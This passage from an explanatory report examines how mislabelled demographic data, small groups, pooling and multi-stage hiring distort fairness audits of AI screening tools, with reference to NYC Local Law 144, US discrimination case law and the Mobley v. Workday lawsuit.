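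ratio = [1 − (1 − R)m] / [1 − (1 − R)u]

The next table applies this to a true ratio of 0.5.

| True minority share | Real members in the labelled minority | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 70% | 0.65 |
| 2% | 48% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 31% | 0.84 |

The same disparity fails the four-fifths rule clearly at 20% and passes it at 1%.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because it rises from 96.4% to 97.9% as the minority share falls from 20% to 1%. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the same problem occurs in regressions. When an analyst uses inferred race instead of true race, each group's estimated effect becomes a mixture of several groups' effects, which pulls the estimated disparities towards the majority even when most labels are correct.

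Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, show the corresponding result for the difference between two groups' rates. The measured gap is smaller than the true gap by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error shares, which are 1 − *m* and *u* in the notation above. In the example, the measured gap is 89% of the true one when the minority's share is 20%, and 31% when it is 1%. They also illustrate the base-rate problem behind this with the surname "Lee", which is on their list of typical Asian surnames. Most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black, because Asian voters are rare there.

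Real labels may be worse than the example assumes, because accuracy tends to be lowest for the smallest groups. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) cites accuracy scores for BISG on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores are between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest American groups, but only 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, who were 0.7% of the health insurance enrollees in the paper's sample.

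Mislabelling distorts the horizontal axis as well. If 2% of the majority are labelled as minority, the labelled share can't fall below 2%, however few real members there are. Writing p* for the labelled share, the measured ratio is approximately

R + (1 − R)e / p*

This is a rising straight line against 1/p*, the same pattern a reserved place produces. In the example, an auditor would infer a clustering share of about 2% that doesn't exist. The line extends back to roughly the true ratio of 0.5, so the auditor can recover the overall disparity from the plot, but only if *s* and *e* are the same in every setting.

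### When labelling errors go with the outcome

Wrong labels can also exaggerate a disparity. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, but an analyst who labels everyone by their neighbourhood's larger group would report 100% and 0%. In about 17 million American mortgage applications, labelling people by neighbourhood also overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants.

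A résumé screen could produce errors of this kind if it responds to names. Suppose it halves the chances of anyone with a typical minority name, and the auditor uses the same names as labels. The majority members whom the auditor mislabels are then penalized too. The measured ratio is 0.5 at every minority share, so the measured disparity doesn't fade as the minority shrinks. The true ratio between the groups is about 0.56, because a tenth of the minority lacks a typical minority name and escapes the penalty. An auditor therefore can't predict which way the labels will distort the plot without some idea of what the model responds to.

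### Corrections and bounds for uncertain labels

An auditor who knows *s* and *e* can find R from the formula for the measured ratio. But when the minority share is near zero, a small mistake in *e* greatly affects the result. Suppose the auditor believes that *e* is 1% when it is 2%, and estimates the minority share from the labels. The corrected ratio is 0.52 at a true share of 20%, which is close to the right answer, but it is 0.76 at a true share of 1%, so most of the false fading remains.

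Another option is to keep each person's group probabilities instead of assigning them to one group. This helps estimate the size of each group. In Florida's voter file, Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning each voter to the most likely race overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

It helps less with measuring disparities. One approach is to count a person with a 31% chance of belonging to the minority as 0.31 of a minority applicant. In the example with a 1% minority, this gives a ratio of 0.86, slightly further from the truth than the 0.84 from fixed labels. Chen and colleagues found that this weighting understated disparities in the mortgage data. LinkedIn uses the weighting to check its models, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024),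 which lists better measures of the uncertainty as future work.

Chasalow and colleagues recommend feeding the probabilities into BIRDiE, a further method that uses surnames to correct the estimate. BIRDiE assumes that once race and location are known, the outcome doesn't depend on the name. This assumption is doubtful for a model that receives names as input, because the auditor is testing, among other things, whether the model responds to them. It may be reasonable for outcomes such as voter turnout or medical results.

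Wastvedt and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis where the auditor assumes a range of labelling errors and reports the resulting range of disparities. Their formula for the error in a group's selection rate has the group's share in the denominator, so the same labelling error distorts the rate far more for a small group. If a group is half the population, an error of up to 3 percentage points puts its estimated share between 47% and 53%. If the group is 1% of the population, the same error could put its estimated share anywhere from 0% to 4%.

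Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that imperfect labels generally can't determine a disparity, even with unlimited data, without assumptions about how errors relate to outcomes. Without making such assumptions, they derive the narrowest range consistent with what the analyst knows. In the example, where the majority's selection rate is 10% and the minority's is 5%, their bounds put the minority's rate between 0 and 15% when its share is 20%, and between 0 and 34% when its share is 1%, so the analyst can't tell from either range which group the model favours.

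### What each remedy costs the test

Pooling several years of records reduces the errors from small counts but doesn't eliminate them. Five years of the opening example would give 50 minority applicants, and the chance that a neutral model selects none of them would fall to 0.5%. But the minority's selection rate would still be below four-fifths of the majority's about 43% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take more than 600 minority applicants, or over 30,000 applicants in total at a 2% share. Pooling also assumes that the employer used the same model throughout. It doesn't correct errors in the labels either, so more data would only make the false ratio of 0.84 more precise.

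Pooling employers can create a disparity even when each one selects without bias. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 applicants. The first has 10 minority applicants and selects 20% of each group, and the second has 100 and selects 5%. Combined, the minority's selection rate is 7 out of 110 and the majority's is 243 out of 1,890, a ratio of 0.49. An auditor can avoid this by calculating the expected number of minority selections at each employer (2 and 5 here) and comparing the total with the actual number. Pooling also leaves the small-minority test with one data point instead of many, which removes the variation the test needs if the employers' minority shares differ.

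Shrinkage pulls a small group's estimate towards that of a larger group, on the assumption that extreme results in small groups are mostly chance. Briscoe and colleagues propose a version that adds λ imaginary people to the small group, with the same mix of results as everyone else, and they recommend a λ between 5 and 20. Their method reduced the average squared error for every group and measure they tested.

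For the small-minority test, though, shrinkage is probably the worst remedy, because it makes a constant disparity look smaller as the group gets smaller, just as wrong labels do. With λ = 10 and a true ratio of 0.5, the average estimate is 0.55 for 100 minority applicants, 0.75 for 10 and 0.83 for 5.

Reporting a confidence interval is safer than reporting the ratio of selection rates alone. If the model selects none of 10 minority applicants, a 95% interval for their selection rate runs from 0 to 31%, so the ratio could be anything from 0 to about 3. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates intervals for large and small groups and shows the group size below which no result would be conclusive. When a model rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the disparity is statistically significant.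 If the minority makes up 1% of applicants, that requires a pool of 3,500. Reliably detecting a halved selection rate would take roughly 250 minority applicants, or a pool of 25,000.

Intervals can mislead an auditor who treats "not significant" as "no disparity". *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, so the score is zero whenever the interval includes zero. Small groups have wide intervals, so this score would fall toward zero as *p* shrinks even if the disparity were constant. An auditor should treat a group without a significant result as unresolved. For the small-minority test, this often leaves no usable points near *p* = 0, so the auditor has to rely on a line drawn from larger shares.

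Self-reported labels are the best remedy for mislabelling, but some people won't answer. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that optional questions about sensitive traits suffer from selection bias, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that answers may be missing more often for some groups than for others. Suppose half of minority applicants and 90% of the rest answer. A 2% minority then makes up only 1.1% of those who answer, and the 10 minority applicants in the opening example become 5. The expected selection rates are still right if answering is unrelated to selection. But if everyone answers except half of the rejected minority applicants, a neutral model appears to favour the minority by a ratio of 1.8.

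Some people also tick the wrong box. If the minority makes up 1% of applicants and 0.5% of majority applicants mistakenly report belonging to it, a third of the self-reported minority will be from the majority, and a true ratio of 0.5 will look like 0.67.

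## What the records of deployed hiring tools leave out

Outsiders rarely see an employer's hiring records, but New York City requires some employers to publish a summary. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted the results online. The results include the number of applicants in each group and the rate at which the tool selected them. In principle, anyone could collect these summaries and plot the disparities against the minority's share.

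### What an audit must compute

According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one of several equal factors doesn't need an audit.

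If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The notice gives an example with about 2,600 applicants to several employers. White men have the highest selection rate in the combined table, at 52.2%. The tool selects 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. That is the only ratio in the example below four-fifths, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

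The rules let an auditor leave out that ratio because these women make up 0.7% of the data, below the 2% threshold for reporting a category's ratio. This makes small groups easy to overlook. But the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio with one division.

Pooling is a bigger problem for the small-minority test. An audit can combine data from every employer that uses the tool, and the required summary doesn't break the results down by employer or job. The test needs many settings with different minority shares, but the summary gives only one share per group. A group that makes up 10% of the pooled data could be 1% of the applicants for some jobs, and the summary wouldn't show it. Collecting more summaries may not help much. An employer can rely on an audit of other employers' data if it has contributed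 its own data or has never used the tool, so a hundred employers might post the same figures.

The rules let an employer use test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but they don't define that term. The minority share in test data depends on how someone assembled the data.

The summary also gives the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, but it doesn't have to show how many of them the tool selected. Missing labels, like wrong ones, matter most for the smallest groups. The notice's example has 250 such people and only 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, whose impact ratio is 0.85. If 10 of the 250 also belonged to that group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.06, depending on how many of the 10 the tool selected.

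### Missing audits

The department that wrote the rules also enforces them. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one.

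The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary from the comptroller's office that 100percentbronx (2025) reprinted. An employer that posts no audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. Employers with poor results presumably have the most reason to publish nothing. If they do withhold their results, the published ratios would look better than the typical ones, but the published audit summaries alone can't show whether this happens.

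The department has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Local Law 144 was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed it alongside new Illinois rules against discriminatory uses of AI in employment. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

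### Jobs differ in more than their minority share

Better enforcement would produce more summaries, but the small-minority test would still need jobs that are alike apart from *p*. Jobs with few women among their applicants may also differ from other jobs in pay, hours and the number of applicants per place.

The amount of competition matters even if every employer uses the same model, because a fixed penalty on minority scores lowers the selection-rate ratio more when the employer is more selective. The table shows this for penalties of 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations, assuming both groups' scores otherwise follow the same bell curve.

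| Majority applicants selected | Minority applicants selected (penalty 0.3) | Selection-rate ratio (penalty 0.3) | Selection-rate ratio (penalty 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.43% | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The ratio falls because the two bell curves differ most, in relative terms, at the top. If competition also varies with the minority share, a plot of the ratio across jobs will mix up their effects. Suppose minority applicants make up 40% of the pool for a job that takes the top 1%, and 3% of the pool for a job that takes the top half. With the larger penalty, the ratio is 0.43 for the first job and 0.76 for the second, so it rises as the minority becomes rarer. A reserved place on each slate would produce the same pattern, so an auditor who plotted the ratio against 1/*p* would infer a clustering share of about 2.6% even though no places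 were reserved.

For tools that score people, New York's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, whatever cut-off the employer uses. A penalty has little effect on the ratio at the median. With the 0.2 penalty and a small minority, the auditor would find a ratio of about 0.84, which is above four-fifths, but an employer who interviewed only the top 10% would have a ratio of 0.69.

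Few employers hire half of their applicants. In a comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year, or about 29 per position. A first screen lets through more people than the employer hires, but a median cut-off is still probably too low for many jobs.

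Combining records from different jobs can reverse the direction of a disparity. Suppose a warehouse job and an analyst job each have 1,000 applicants, and the tool used for both lowers every minority applicant's score by 0.3 standard deviations.

| Job | Minority applicants | Minority selected | Majority applicants | Majority selected | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 | 153 (38%) | 600 | 300 (50%) | 0.76 |
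| Analyst | 50 | 3 (6%) | 950 | 95 (10%) | 0.60 |
| Combined | 450 | 156 (35%) | 1,550 | 395 (25%) | 1.36 |

In the combined figures, the tool appears to favour the minority because most minority applicants applied for the job that was easier to get. A New York summary would have to include only the last row.

An auditor with the scores could avoid the problem with cut-offs by comparing average scores within each job. The gap would be 0.3 standard deviations whether the employer took half of the applicants or one in a hundred. The gap would still include any real difference between the two groups' records, so it would not isolate a learned preference.

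The model can change as well. In the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, while GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points. If a vendor switched from the first model to the second halfway through an audit year, with equal numbers of applicants before and after, the average gap would be about 0.8 points in favour of White names, which doesn't match either model's gap.

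### The pool changes at every stage

Hiring can involve several stages of selection before and after the model compares applicants. Sourcing software may invite some people to apply. A knock-out question, such as whether an applicant can work nights, may then automatically screen out some of those who apply. The model ranks those who remain, and a recruiter may read from the top of the list and stop after finding enough good candidates.

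The rules allow an auditor to divide the number of people who move forward by the number who applied. Applicants rejected by a knock-out question then count towards the tool's ratio, like those removed by the location filter in the earlier example. A filter and a preference can look identical in the records, and only a count taken between the two stages can tell them apart.

Even that count would leave out the effect of ranking. If a recruiter reads only the first 50 names on a list of 500, the other 450 people are never in the effective pool. Some of them may still have scored above the median, and a New York audit of the scores would count those people as successes.

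*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a US Supreme Court case about promotions in a state agency, includes figures for two stages. On a written test, 26 of 48 Black candidates and 206 of 259 White candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the White rate. The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the White candidates who had passed, so the Black promotion rate at this stage was about 2.5 times the White rate. Over the whole process, the Black rate was 1.7 times the White rate, so comparing only the first and last counts would have hidden the test's effect. The Court held that the favourable final result did not excuse the test, because the law protects each person's opportunity to compete for a promotion.

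### Applicants respond to the screener

Who applies may also depend on whether a person or an AI will evaluate them. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,191 people in the UK. Participants wrote short job applications and then decided whether to apply under four arrangements, in which the scorer was a person, GPT-4o, a person advised by GPT-4o, or GPT-4o advised by a person. Applicants received £16 if they ranked first in a group of four and nothing otherwise, while participants who didn't apply received a guaranteed £4.

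When GPT-4o alone did the scoring instead of a person, the share of women who applied fell from 33.4% to 28.8%, and the share of men fell from 33.1% to 30.0%. When a person decided with GPT-4o's advice, the men's rate nearly recovered, to 32.4%, but the women's rate reached only 31.0%. Telling the evaluator the candidates' gender had no effect on who applied.

The drops are reasonably good evidence that AI scoring puts some people off, but weaker evidence that it puts off more women than men. Women's rate fell by 1.4 percentage points more than men's, but the p-values for the two drops imply a standard error of about 2.4 points on that difference. Nearly all of the difference comes from competitive participants, those who had chosen to compete for pay in an earlier task. Among everyone else, men's rate fell slightly more than women's, by 4.5 points against 4.2.

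The effect on the pool was also small. By these figures, women made up about 49.7% of applicants when a person did the scoring and 48.6% when GPT-4o did. The mix of women who apply could matter more. Less competitive women received the highest scores from GPT-4o of any subgroup, but they applied less often than competitive women and men. If AI screening discourages these women in particular, the women who still apply will have lower scores on average. Women's selection rate could then fall without any change in how the model scores them.

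Irlenbusch and colleagues cite field evidence of the opposite effect. A 2024 study by Avery and colleagues found that the prospect of AI assessment could more than double women's share of the top applicants for technology jobs. The women in that study expected AI to be less prejudiced than people. The direction of the effect therefore probably depends on the job and on what applicants believe about the tool. Local Law 144 may strengthen the effect, because it requires employers to tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

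For the small-minority test, this means *p* can depend on the model. If women avoid employers whose tools have a reputation for rejecting them, the employers whose tools penalize women most will tend to have the smallest shares of women in their applicant pools. A plot would then show larger penalties at smaller minority shares, even if each tool gives women the same weight however many of them apply.

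### Which pool the law compares

American courts faced this problem long before AI screening. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), women challenged Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The Supreme Court accepted national figures on height and weight instead of the state's applicant records, because people who know they can't meet a requirement may not apply.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided the same year, the size of the disparity depended heavily on the choice of pool. Over two years, a suburban school district near St. Louis hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black (3.7%). Black teachers were 15.4% of teachers in the surrounding county and the city together, but 5.7% in the county alone. The district wanted to exclude the city because its schools aimed for a teaching staff that was half Black, which may have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs.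 Using these shares as the pool's makeup, the selection-rate ratio is 0.21 and the Coleman index is −0.14 with the city included, compared with 0.64 and −0.02 without it. The Court told the lower court to decide which area was the right comparison.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a comparison between unskilled workers at Alaskan salmon canneries, most of whom were not White, and workers in better-paid jobs there, most of whom were. The Court held that the plaintiffs should have compared the people in the better-paid jobs with qualified people in the labour market, or with qualified applicants if labour-market figures were too hard to get. It also required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. In 1991, Congress reversed other parts of the decision but kept this requirement, with an exception for decision processes whose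 parts can't be separated.

Limiting the pool to qualified people removes a difference that an employer may be entitled to consider. But with a screening tool, the definition of "qualified" may itself be in dispute. If the tool underrates older applicants' skills and the auditor uses its skill scores to decide who was qualified, the comparison will miss part of the disparity it was meant to measure.

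### The claims against Workday

Workday, which sells recruiting software, has raised this issue in the most prominent American lawsuit over AI screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. His case relies on *disparate impact*, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended the harm.

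In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to be notified of the age claim against Workday so that they could join it. Workday had objected that the group mixed qualified and unqualified applicants. According to Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a plaintiff can make an initial case of disparate impact without proving they were qualified. The alleged injury is losing the chance to compete on equal terms, which can happen to unqualified applicants too. Lin added that including unqualified applicants might make a disparate impact harder to prove later, and that qualifications could affect claims for damages.

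The order also separates the tool from the employer's own choices, as an auditor would want, by excluding from the group anyone whom the software rejected only on criteria that the employer had set. If Workday argues that employers' preferences caused any disparity, the parties can address that with evidence about how the system works. Lin noted that a net disparity across employers can support a claim even if some employers show none. Statistically, a net figure would need to be adjusted for the mix of jobs, since combining the warehouse and analyst jobs reversed the direction of the disparity.

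The case has since grown. In June 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a federal disability claim about indirect signals such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed applicants to bring age claims based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

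On September 14, the plaintiffs asked to bring the case as a class action, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. They allege, and Workday disputes, that the company trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. If the plaintiffs are right, the strength of any preference could differ between employers, which would undermine the small-minority test.

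Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to the summary of the filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data produced for the case contain no ages. The hearing on both motions is scheduled for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

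Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most applications fail anyway. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, a rate of about 7.6%. If a feature halved someone's chances, the share of their applications that ended without an offer would rise from about 92% to 96%, a change few applicants would notice. Comparing the outcomes of all applications at the two groups of employers would be more informative, but it would require the applicants' ages and some adjustment for differences between the employers.

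### The records a test would need

Some of the missing information probably exists already. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features and that, with a customer's consent, it can look up the score its skills-matching tool gave an applicant. To run the small-minority test, an auditor would need such records for every stage of every job.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
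| Each group's numbers entering and leaving every stage, including sourcing and knock-out questions | Calculating a separate ratio for each stage |
| Results for each job, with the cut-off and the number of places | Comparing jobs that are similarly hard to get |
| Model version and settings for each decision | Keeping different models apart |
| Scores, ranks and how far down the list the recruiter read | Measuring gaps in scores and finding the recruiter's effective pool |
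| Counts and selections for every group, however small, and for people whose group is unknown | Adding up results across similar jobs and setting limits on the effect of missing labels |

A large employer could have enough data if it grouped similar jobs. If a minority made up 1% of NYU Langone's applications, that would be about 3,700 a year but only 0.29 per position. About three-quarters of positions would have no minority applicant, so single jobs would be useless as data points. When an employer rejects 90% of applicants, reliably detecting a halved selection rate takes roughly 250 minority applicants, so the hospital could form about 14 sets of similar jobs from a year's applications. The test depends most on sets in which the minority share is well below 1%, and those sets would have to be larger.

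Publishing results for each job could expose individuals. If only one Native American woman applied for a job, a selection rate of 0% would reveal that she was rejected. An employer could give the full log to the independent auditor and publish only combined results for sets of jobs.

Application logs don't include people who decided not to apply. To find out whether the tool affects who applies, an employer could randomly assign similar vacancies to AI or human screening, tell potential applicants which one to expect, and compare the applicant pools.
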